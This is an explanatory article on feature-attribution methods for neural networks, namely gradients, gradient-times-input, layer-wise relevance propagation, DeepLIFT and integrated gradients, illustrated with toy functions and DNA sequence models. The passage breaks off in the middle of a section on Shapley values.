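# Gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and in-silico mutagenesis: how feature attribution works and what it cannot explain

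## What a feature attribution is, and what it is applied to

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning methods for explaining single predictions. Given a trained model and one input, a method gives each part of the input (each feature) a score for how much it mattered to the output. In a photograph the features are pixels, in a loan application they are items such as age or income, and in a stretch of DNA they are the letters. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the result as a vector φ(f, x), with one entry for each feature of the input x, where f is a model that outputs a single number. They distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they define as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Attribution scores concern only one prediction, and computing them does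 not require understanding the model.

Genomics has relied on three methods in particular, and has applied them mostly to neural networks. Gradient-times-input multiplies each input value by the slope of the model's output with respect to that input. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input. In-silico mutagenesis changes the input on a computer and runs the model again.

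### Neural networks, logits and gradients

A neural network is a calculation that repeats one step many times. In each step, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The nonlinear function lets a network make one input count only when another is present, which stacked layers of weighted sums could not do alone because they would reduce to a single weighted sum. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce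 the error. Attribution is applied after training, when the weights are fixed.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a protein binds a stretch of DNA, the last weighted sum is called the logit and can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), converts it to a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 5 becomes 0.993, and a logit of 10 becomes 0.99995. The probability barely changes when the logit doubles from 5 to 10, so it is a poor quantity to divide among features. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), who present DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compute scores for the logit for this reason. If they used the probability, a stronger contribution to the logit would not always produce a higher score.

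The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output rises for a very small increase in that input. A procedure called the backward pass computes all the slopes together by working from the output back to the input, multiplying the slopes of successive steps using the chain rule. For example, if y = 2 × ReLU(3x − 1), the ReLU's input at x = 1 is 2. Because this is positive, the ReLU's slope is 1, and the slope of y is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. At x = 0 the ReLU's input is −1, so its slope is 0 and the slope of y is also 0, even though raising x to 1 would raise y from 0 to 4. Zeros like this cause much of the trouble with gradients. The great advantage of gradients is speed, since a backward pass takes about as much computation as one more prediction, whether the input has two features or a million.

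### DNA as an input

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Some stretches encode proteins. Others regulate genes when proteins called transcription factors attach to them and increase or decrease the genes' activity. Each transcription factor tends to bind to a short pattern of letters, called its motif. GATA1, for example, binds to sequences such as GATAA and GATTA. Because a transcription factor can usually bind to some variations of its pattern, biologists tend to write a motif as a position weight matrix, a table of how strongly each letter at each position favours binding.

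The catalogue of motifs is still incomplete. Humans have an estimated 1,600 transcription factors, and a 2018 survey found no established motif for more than a quarter of them. *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity* (Jolma, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 4,000 experiments on 332 putative and poorly characterised factors, which yielded motifs for 177. A model that predicts binding well from the letters alone may have learned patterns that no catalogue lists, and attribution is one way to look for them.

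A network takes numbers as input, so programmers use one-hot encoding, which writes each DNA letter as four numbers: A is 1,0,0,0; C is 0,1,0,0; G is 0,0,1,0; and T is 0,0,0,1. A sequence of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers, of which 200 are ones. Numbering the letters from 1 to 4, though shorter, would place G between C and T, an order with no basis in chemistry.

A sequence model is a network that takes such an input and predicts a measured activity. In many of these models, the first layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, along the sequence. A filter for GATAA could have a weight of 1 for the correct letter at each of its five positions, a weight of 0 for every other letter, and a bias of −4. An exact match gives 5 − 4 = 1. One wrong letter gives 0, and two or more give a negative number, which the ReLU turns into 0. Later layers combine the filters' outputs.

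Trained filters are not this tidy, so a biologist cannot read the motifs straight off the weights. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, trained a network with 300 first-layer filters to predict which stretches of DNA are open to proteins in 164 types of cell. Twelve of those filters matched overlapping portions or variants of the 19-letter site for a single protein, CTCF. The network combines these pieces only in later layers, which is a reason to use scores that take the whole calculation into account.

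The simplest case is a model that reads about 200 letters of DNA and outputs a logit for the binding of one protein. Shrikumar and colleagues built an artificial version. They generated random 200-letter sequences, with A and T somewhat more common than C and G, and inserted motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into some of them. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had only GATA1, a quarter had only TAL1, and a quarter had neither. Each inserted motif appeared up to three times. A small network then had to predict whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1. The planted motifs stand in for binding, and the experimenters know which letters they planted.

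Working models take much longer sequences as input. *Basset* takes 600 letters. AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, takes a million, along with a specified tissue, cell type or cell state, as Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. Larger models require more computation. Many newer models also predict a whole profile of activity along the sequence, while an attribution method needs one number to explain. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that how a user reduces the profile to one number can strongly affect the scores.

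### Attribution maps and three questions

An attribution map is the set of scores for all positions of one input. Genomics papers often draw it as the sequence itself, with each letter's height showing the size of its score and letters with negative scores drawn upside down below the line. A GATAA site that raised the logit then appears as a group of tall letters. Kelley and colleagues also drew a heat map with a column for each position, a row for each possible letter, and a colour showing how much substituting that letter changes the prediction.

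A tall letter can stand for quite different quantities, because there are three questions that a score may answer.

- How does the output respond to a tiny change in the feature? The answer is the slope, ∂f/∂xi, at the input in hand. For DNA this means raising the entry for an A from 1 to, say, 1.001, a change that corresponds to no actual sequence.
- How much of the difference from a reference belongs to the feature? The user picks a reference input x′, for example a sequence with no signal in it. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is then a fixed amount, and each feature receives a share. If the shares add up exactly to the difference, the method has the property of completeness.
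- What happens if something else replaces the feature? The answer is the output for the original input minus the output after the replacement. Nothing forces these numbers to add up to any total.

For a plain weighted sum, f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b, it makes little difference which of these a person has in mind. The slope for feature i is wi. Its natural share of the difference is wi(xi − xi′), and replacing xi with xi′ lowers the output by exactly that amount. The three answers diverge when the function is nonlinear, as neural networks are.

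*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) notes that users commonly turn to attributions to learn how a model's output would change if the input were slightly different, and proves that many methods' scores cannot be read this way. The result covers methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. With such a method, a positive score does not in general imply that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

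### Three toy functions

Real networks are too large to check by hand. Three functions of two inputs, each small enough to work through on paper, show where the answers separate:

- EITHER: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- BOTH: y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- HALF EACH: y = (x1 + x2)/2

x1 and x2 can represent two binding sites, with 1 for a site that is present and 0 for one that is absent.

| Input (x1, x2) | EITHER | BOTH | HALF EACH |
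|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output of EITHER rises with the sum of its inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat, so a second site adds nothing once one is present. Shrikumar and colleagues use this small network to illustrate saturation, where the output no longer responds to small changes in the features that produced it, or to a change in only one of them. A sequence model can saturate in the same way when a sequence contains two copies of a motif and one would be enough.

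BOTH stays at zero until the sum passes 1, so one site alone leaves the output at zero. The simulated task of detecting GATA1 and TAL1 together has this form. HALF EACH is an average, so each site adds a half regardless of the other. Unlike HALF EACH, EITHER and BOTH have an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

The input to explain is always (1, 1), and the reference, where a method needs one, is (0, 0). All three functions output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so the attributions from any method with completeness sum to 1 for each function. But someone asking why the output was 1 would expect a different answer for each function, namely that one site would have been enough, that both were needed, or that each contributed half.

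### Explaining the model and explaining the biology

Biologists usually train a sequence model to learn which letters matter in a cell. Attribution scores, however, measure what the model relies on, which may differ from what matters in the cell. Suppose that a protein binds to motif A, and that motif B does nothing but nearly always sits beside A in the training data. A network could predict binding very well from B alone, and accurate scores for that network would attribute the prediction to B.

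*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two aims using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the features in every possible order and averages the change in output that each one brings. At each step, the calculation needs stand-in values for the features not yet added. The "interventional" version chooses them without regard to the features already added. The "observational" version chooses values that would be expected given those features, which lets correlated features share credit. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so it received an interventional score of zero, but it still received some observational credit because it is correlated with the inputs.

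The interventional and observational versions each did better in one of two experiments. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average one by one, in order of score. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which is what a rejected applicant would want from an explanation. In the second experiment, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response, which was the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few features out of a correlated group, and found that the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. Because the models were linear and the drug response was artificial, the experiments don't show how large the gap would be for a deep network on real DNA. The cause of the gap is general, though.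 A model that can predict from one of several correlated features can ignore the others, and scores that are faithful to the model will then give those others little or no credit.

Gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and in-silico mutagenesis all compute their scores by running the model, so the scores describe the model. Drawing biological conclusions from them also requires assuming that the model has learned the right pattern, which no attribution method can establish. Nagai and colleagues point out that a misleading interpretation may come from a model that generalises poorly, even when the attribution method works correctly. Jolma and colleagues describe a long-standing controversy over how much a protein's motif determines where it binds in living cells, compared with DNA packaging and partner proteins. An attribution map may correctly show that the model relies on a perfect GATA1 site,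 but GATA1 may still be absent from that site in a given cell, and finding out requires an experiment on cells.

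## Gradients and gradient-times-input

The simplest attribution method uses the slopes from a backward pass as the scores. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this method to image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. The paper starts with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a bias. The size of a pixel's weight is then a fair measure of its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that sum are the slopes at that image. A small change to a pixel with a steep slope changes the class score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

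They took the absolute value of each slope and, in colour images, kept the largest of the three slopes for each pixel's red, green and blue values. To test the maps, they entered the object-finding task of a 2013 image recognition competition, using each map as the starting point for a colour-based program that outlined the object. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image, against 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner's network, theirs had been trained only on image labels, without object locations, so the slopes must carry some information about where an object is.

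Taking the absolute value of each gradient removes its sign, so a letter of DNA that helps a protein bind can look identical in the resulting map to one that hinders binding.

### Multiplying by the input

A slope measures how fast a prediction changes with an input, but people often want to know how much the input contributed to the prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An investor with a spare dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and put it in the second. But if she has already put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

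Multiplying each slope by the amount present gives gradient-times-input:

φi = xi × ∂f/∂xi

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, an early account of DeepLIFT, justify the product with a first-order Taylor expansion. This approximates a function near a point by its tangent there. With all slopes taken at the input x, the approximate output at some other input x′ is

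f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σ (xi′ − xi) × ∂f/∂xi

Rearranging splits the difference between the two outputs into one term per feature:

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σ (xi − xi′) × ∂f/∂xi

If every xi′ is zero, each term becomes xi × ∂f/∂xi. Gradient-times-input therefore estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. Shrikumar and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that this all-zeros reference is implicit in the method. Users don't have to choose it, so it's easy to overlook.

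The estimate is exact for a weighted sum, but it can be wrong for a network because it assumes that the slope at x stays the same all the way to zero. Attribution patching uses the same approximation in language models to estimate the effect of replacing one internal component's activity with its activity on another prompt. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to how the network downstream of the component responds, rather than to nonlinearity at the component itself. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slopes change, made the estimates more accurate in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

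The implicit zero also affects how the maps look. In a greyscale image with black as zero, black pixels always score zero, however steep their slopes, so some of the crispness that makes gradient-times-input attractive comes from the input itself. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, compared saliency maps with a method equivalent to gradient-times-input on handwritten digits. For a 4, the saliency map highlighted the gap at the top, where a stroke would turn the digit into a 9. The product gave almost no score to anything outside the pen strokes. Its maps were crisp on clean images but deteriorated as the researchers added noise, while the saliency maps stayed fairly stable.

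### What the product keeps in DNA

With one-hot encoding, each position in a sequence has four entries and so four slopes. Suppose a position holds a G and the slopes for A, C, G and T are 0.2, −0.1, 0.9 and 0.3. Multiplying them by the input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. The score is the slope for the letter present, because the other three slopes are multiplied by zero.

Those three slopes are needed to tell whether G is better than the alternatives. If all four slopes were 0.9, the G would score 0.9, even though to first order no substitution would change the output. If the slope for G were 0 and the other three were −0.9, the G would score 0, even though any substitution would lower the output by about 0.9.

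Gradient-times-input compares the sequence with an input of all zeros, and it is hard to say what that comparison means. Changing the 1 for G to 0 leaves 0,0,0,0, which stands for none of the four letters. For a 200-letter sequence, the full reference is 800 zeros, which doesn't encode any DNA sequence. Deleting the letters wouldn't produce it either, because deletion shortens the sequence and leaves no blanks. A biologist can, however, interpret a comparison with a random sequence, or with a C in place of the G.

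Evidence that this matters in practice comes from proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of unit and are encoded in a similar way. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes a model that can raise or lower a chosen property of a protein, using attribution scores to choose which 5% of the sequence to mask. In a test on 50 proteins and 14 properties, the average change was 0.0187 with plain gradients and 0.0313 with gradient-times-input. Replacing the implicit zero with the model's own mask token, a symbol for a hidden position, and multiplying the gradient by the input minus the mask increased the average change to 0.0435.

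### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) rejected slopes altogether in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They argued that the slope of a function at a point has no direct relationship to its value there, just as you can't work out a hill's height from its steepness. They wanted scores that add up to the output, so they proposed a procedure that divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network.

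The procedure starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the output. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. If unit i has activity ai and feeds unit j through a weight wij, and the whole weighted sum at j is zj, then i receives

Ri←j = (ai × wij / zj) × Rj

If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(2x1 + x2), and output y = 3h. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, h is 4 and y is 12. The hidden unit has a relevance of 12, which is divided between the inputs in proportion to their contributions to its sum. Each input contributes 2 of the 4, so each receives 6. Gradient-times-input gives the same values, because the slopes of y are 6 for x1 and 3 for x2, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 6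 and 6.

Kindermans and colleagues and, separately, Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that for ReLU networks this rule gives the same scores as gradient-times-input. The relevance of a hidden unit contains the unit's activity as a factor, and the rule divides that relevance by the unit's weighted input sum. For an active ReLU, the activity equals this sum, so the two cancel, leaving the product of the weights along each path, which is also what the chain rule gives. An inactive ReLU has zero activity and zero slope, so both methods pass nothing through it.

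The equivalence has conditions:

- The nonlinear functions must be ReLUs. (The proof by Kindermans and colleagues also allows max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values.) Ancona and colleagues show that the rule amounts to replacing the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU the two are the same, but for a sigmoid with an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50 and the slope is 0.25. In their tests on networks with sigmoid units, the rule piled its scores onto a few features.
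- There must be no numerical stabiliser. Bach and colleagues add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost nothing, and it absorbs some of the relevance. The two methods agree exactly only as that number shrinks to zero.
- The simplest case has no biases. With biases, the equivalence still holds if the denominator includes them, as though each bias were an extra input, but then part of the output goes to the biases and the feature scores no longer add up to it.

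The original objection to slopes loses its force for a ReLU network without biases. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, a paper mainly about tests that randomise a network's weights or training labels, give a two-line proof. Scaling every input of such a network by a positive number λ scales its output by λ as well, so f(λx) = λf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ to 1 gives

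Σ xi × ∂f/∂xi = f(x)

The slopes at x then determine the value at x, and because such a network outputs zero when its input is all zeros, gradient-times-input has completeness. But most networks used in practice have biases. For one randomly chosen image, Gupta and Arora plotted the sum of the scores against the logits of a large image classifier with biases and found a roughly linear relationship. They had no theory to explain it. Such a relationship would help in comparing classes for the same image, but a sum that is only proportional to the output doesn't show how much of the output each feature accounts for.

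### Saturation and thresholds

Two of the three toy functions have biases, and their scores at (1, 1) show what can go wrong.

| Function | Slopes at (1, 1) | Gradient-times-input | Sum of scores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BOTH | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HALF EACH | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In EITHER, the input to the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU is inactive, the function is saturated, and both slopes are zero. The zeros correctly describe local sensitivity, since slightly weakening either site, or both, would leave the output at 1. But they give neither site credit for the output being 1 rather than 0, even though the two sites are the only possible reason. Multiplying the slopes by the inputs still gives zero. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by measuring how much each unit's activity differs from its activity on a reference input.

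BOTH has the opposite fault, because its scores add up to twice the output. Each site scores 1, the whole output, since removing either one would make the output zero. Only the scores for HALF EACH, which is linear, add up to the output.

A sigmoid at the end of a network saturates too. Its slope falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to about 0.000045 at a logit of 10, so gradients of the probability would be tiny for the model's most confident predictions.

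In a 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated 200-letter DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. The negative examples contained only one of the two. In the sequence they plotted, gradient-times-input missed the GATA pattern, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. The plot shows that a network can rely on a pattern and still have almost no gradient there, but it is a single example chosen by DeepLIFT's inventors, so it can't establish how often this happens.

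Biases cause a different problem near the point where a unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the slope are both 0, so gradient-times-input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score is 10.1. The remaining −10 belongs to the bias, which doesn't appear in an attribution map. Increasing the input by 0.2 therefore raises the output by 0.1 but the score by 10.1.

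The GATAA filter described earlier, with weights of 1 for the correct letters and a bias of −4, has the same artefact. An exact match produces an output of 1, but its five letters score 1 each, for a total of 5. A filter with weights of 0.2 and no bias would also output 1 for an exact match, but its letters would score 0.2 each. The first filter's letters would be five times as tall on the map for the same output, purely because of a threshold. Some gradient methods divide the biases' contribution among the inputs, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) puts these methods in a separate group. They need a rule for dividing it, because the slopes alone don't determine how much each input should get.

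### Slopes in directions that DNA never takes

One-hot encoding adds a source of noise unrelated to saturation. The four entries for a position always sum to 1, so they lie on a flat, three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space, like a plane in ordinary space. The four letters are the corners of a tetrahedron, or simplex, on that surface, so replacing one letter with another stays on the surface. Raising all four entries together moves off it, where no training or test sequence lies.

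A network can therefore have any slope off the surface without making worse predictions. For example, adding 10 to all four of the GATAA filter's weights at the first position gives G a weight of 11 and the other letters a weight of 10. Every DNA sequence has exactly one letter at that position, so lowering the bias from −4 to −14 cancels the change. The two filters then give the same output for every sequence, and no amount of DNA data could show which is right. Yet on an exact match, the first G scores 1 with the original filter and 11 with the altered one.

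Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, propose removing the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Let G = (gA, gC, gG, gT) be the four slopes at one position, and μ their mean. The direction perpendicular to the surface is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 1. The component of G along n is

G · n = ½(gA + gC + gG + gT) = 2μ

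Taking that component away leaves

G − (G · n)n = G − 2μ × ½(1, 1, 1, 1) = (gA − μ, gC − μ, gG − μ, gT − μ)

Subtracting the mean slope at each position removes the arbitrary difference and takes one line of code. At the first position, the original filter has a mean slope of 0.25, so the G scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The altered filter has a mean slope of 10.25 there, so the G also scores 11 − 10.25 = 0.75.

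Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended a related step in 2016. They subtracted the mean from the four weights at each position of the first-layer filters and adjusted the bias to compensate, which leaves the predictions unchanged. If every first-layer filter is adjusted this way, the four slopes at each position average zero. Both versions also change the implicit reference from no letter to an equal mixture of the four letters, because gG − μ is the gradient multiplied by the input minus (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

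To measure the noise in practice, Majdandzic and colleagues used 20,000 synthetic sequences from an earlier study, each 200 letters long. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs drawn from a set for five proteins, and negative sequences contained motifs drawn from a much larger pool. They trained four kinds of network to separate the two classes, 50 times each from different random starting weights. Because the sequences were synthetic, they knew where the motifs were and could check each map against those positions. The correction consistently improved saliency maps by three measures of similarity, and it also improved three more elaborate gradient methods.

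They also measured the angle between the gradient and the surface at each position. At 45 degrees, the part of the gradient that the data don't constrain is as long as the part along the surface. In one of their deeper networks, about 10 to 20% of the positions in a map had angles above 45 degrees, and about 5 to 15% had angles above 60. They also reported angles above 30 degrees at 20 to 40% of positions, but this is less concerning because even the tidy GATAA filter produces an angle of exactly 30 degrees. The altered filter produces one of about 88. Larger random starting weights led to larger angles, which fits the idea that training leaves some of the unconstrained part in place because removing it wouldn't improve any prediction.

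The evidence from real data is weaker. Nobody knows the correct map for networks trained on measurements of protein binding in cells, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map from 50 networks as a substitute. Positions with larger angles moved closer to this average after correction. That is encouraging if the networks' errors are random, but an error shared by all 50 would remain in the average. They compared maps by eye for several published kinds of model, and for some of these they deliberately picked sequences with large angles and with motifs that were clear after correction.

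The paper acknowledges that many large angles occur at positions with low scores, where the correction makes little visible difference, and that it can't remove noise from other sources. The correction also doesn't fix saturation. If all four slopes are zero, their mean is also zero, and the position stays blank.

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, derived the same subtraction differently, by using differences between slopes to estimate the effects of mutations. The corrected score therefore estimates how far the output with the present letter exceeds the average output over all four letters at that position. This estimate relies on local slopes, but one backward pass computes it for every position. In-silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction, because it runs the model only on real sequences of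 letters, where the slope off the surface has no effect.

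## DeepLIFT: contributions measured against a reference

Subtracting the mean slope removes one kind of noise from a gradient map, but a saturated position still scores zero. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) replaces slopes with differences between two runs of the network, one on the input being explained and one on a reference input that the user picks as a neutral case. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image as the reference. For DNA, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

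### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

Running the network on the reference gives every unit a reference activity t⁰, and running it on the input gives the unit an activity t. The difference-from-reference is Δt = t − t⁰. A saturated unit has a slope of zero, but its difference from the reference can still be large.

Each feature xi receives a contribution C(xi → t) to the output t, and the contributions must add up:

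Σ C(xi → t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, which is another name for completeness. DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to biases, because they are the same in the input and reference runs and cancel in the subtraction.

Completeness fixes the total but leaves countless ways to divide it. DeepLIFT settles the division one layer at a time, using a multiplier, which is the contribution per unit of difference:

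m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a slope measured over a finite step. If inputs xi feed hidden units hj, and these feed t, the multipliers combine in the same way as slopes do in the ordinary chain rule:

m(xi → t) = Σj m(xi → hj) × m(hj → t)

This preserves completeness. The inputs' contributions to each hidden unit add up to Δhj, and the hidden units' contributions to the output add up to Δt, so the inputs' contributions to the output also add up to Δt. DeepLIFT therefore needs only a rule for each type of layer, and one backward pass gives every feature's score.

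For a weighted sum, the Linear rule uses the weights as multipliers. For a nonlinear function with a single input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the whole difference in the output must be attributed to that input, so the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δoutput/Δinput. When the input is very close to its reference value, both differences approach zero, and software uses the gradient instead.

The toy function EITHER, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), illustrates the procedure. On the reference (0, 0), the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1. On the input (1, 1), it receives −1 and outputs 0. Its input changes by −2 and its output by −1, so its multiplier is 0.5, although its slope at (1, 1) is zero. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each site to the output is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each site changes by 1, so each scores 0.5.

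In BOTH, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is again 0.5 and each site scores 0.5. In HALF EACH, the weights are 0.5, so each site also scores 0.5. DeepLIFT corrects the totals that gradient-times-input got wrong, 0 for EITHER and 2 for BOTH, but it gives all three functions the same scores, so a reader of the map can't tell them apart. The two sites are interchangeable in all three functions, so any method that treats them alike and has completeness must give each of them 0.5.

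Rescale also removes the jump in score at a threshold. For y = ReLU(x − 10) with a reference of 0, the score at x = 10.1 is 0.1, the same as the output, where gradient-times-input gave 10.1. For the GATAA filter with its bias of −4, the ReLU's input rises from −4 on an all-zeros reference to 1 on an exact match, and its output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 1/5, so each of the five letters scores 0.2 instead of the 1 that gradient-times-input gave.

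### Why the scores are for the logit

A probability can't rise above 1, so under completeness each feature gets a smaller score when more features support the prediction. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues apply a sigmoid to x1 + x2. With both reference inputs at 0, the reference probability is 0.5. If x1 is 100 and x2 is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1 and x1 gets a score of 0.5. If x2 is also 100, the probability hardly changes, but the score of x1 halves to 0.25. If the scores are computed on the logit instead, x1 gets 100 in both cases.

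A model that chooses among several classes usually uses the softmax function to convert its class scores to positive probabilities that sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, so a feature that raises every class score equally gets a contribution of zero.

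### Cancellation and the RevealCancel rule

Rescale fails when a positive and a negative contribution enter the same unit. For example, min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, equals x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (2, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so its multiplier is 1, and it passes on contributions of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2. Subtracting these from the direct contribution of x1, which is 2, leaves x1 with 2 − 2 = 0 and x2 with 0 + 1 = 1, so Rescale attributes the whole output to x2 even though the minimum depends on both inputs.

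The scores (0, 1) add up correctly, but they hide the role of x1. If x1 were 0, the minimum would also be 0. The input x2 affects the ReLU's output only because x1 has switched the ReLU on, and Rescale does not account for this dependence.

The RevealCancel rule treats the two signs separately. It divides the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δ⁺ and a negative part Δ⁻, and measures the effect of each part twice, once on its own and once after the other part is in place. With z⁰ for the unit's reference input and f for its nonlinear function, the positive part's share of the output is

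½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δ⁻)]

and the negative part's share is the same with the signs exchanged. In the minimum example, z⁰ is 0, Δ⁺ is 2 and Δ⁻ is −1. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 2 on its own and by 1 after the negative part, for an average of 1.5. The negative part has no effect on its own and lowers the output by 1 after the positive part, for an average of −0.5. Subtracting these shares from x1 gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

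When all the contributions to a unit have the same sign, RevealCancel reduces to Rescale, so it doesn't change the scores for EITHER or BOTH. It can also give letters nonzero scores when a filter's output hasn't changed. Suppose a filter receives −1 on the reference and, on a real sequence, some letters add 3 and others subtract 3. Its input is still −1 and its output is still 0, so Rescale gives all these letters zero. RevealCancel gives the positive letters a total of 1 and the negative letters a total of −1, because the positive letters would have switched the filter on by themselves. If the filter's sub-threshold input is only noise, these scores add noise to the map, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale for such cases.

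### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan presented another remedy for saturation in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

φi = (xi − xi′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. Adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change, so the scores have completeness. For EITHER, both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so each site scores 0.5. A program usually can't solve the integral exactly, so it samples points on the line and runs a backward pass at each. Sarpong and Commey say the usual number of points is between 20 and 300, while DeepLIFT needs one backward pass.

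DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is closely related to integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues showed that Rescale is an ordinary backward pass that replaces each nonlinear function's slope with the ratio Δoutput/Δinput, followed by multiplication by xi − xi′. That ratio is the function's average slope between its reference input and its actual input. DeepLIFT therefore averages each unit's slopes separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line from the reference to the input and then averages the products. The two methods give the same attributions in a network with one layer of nonlinear units, but they can differ in deeper networks because an average of products generally differs from a product of averages.

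DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same attributions as gradient-times-input in a ReLU network without biases when the reference is all zeros. Every unit then has a reference activity of zero, so the ratio Δoutput/Δinput is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, the same as its slope. The two methods can differ only if the network has biases or another nonlinear function, or if the reference is not all zeros.

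### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over every order of adding the features, can also use a single reference. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all others have their reference values. With d features, the score of feature i is

φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

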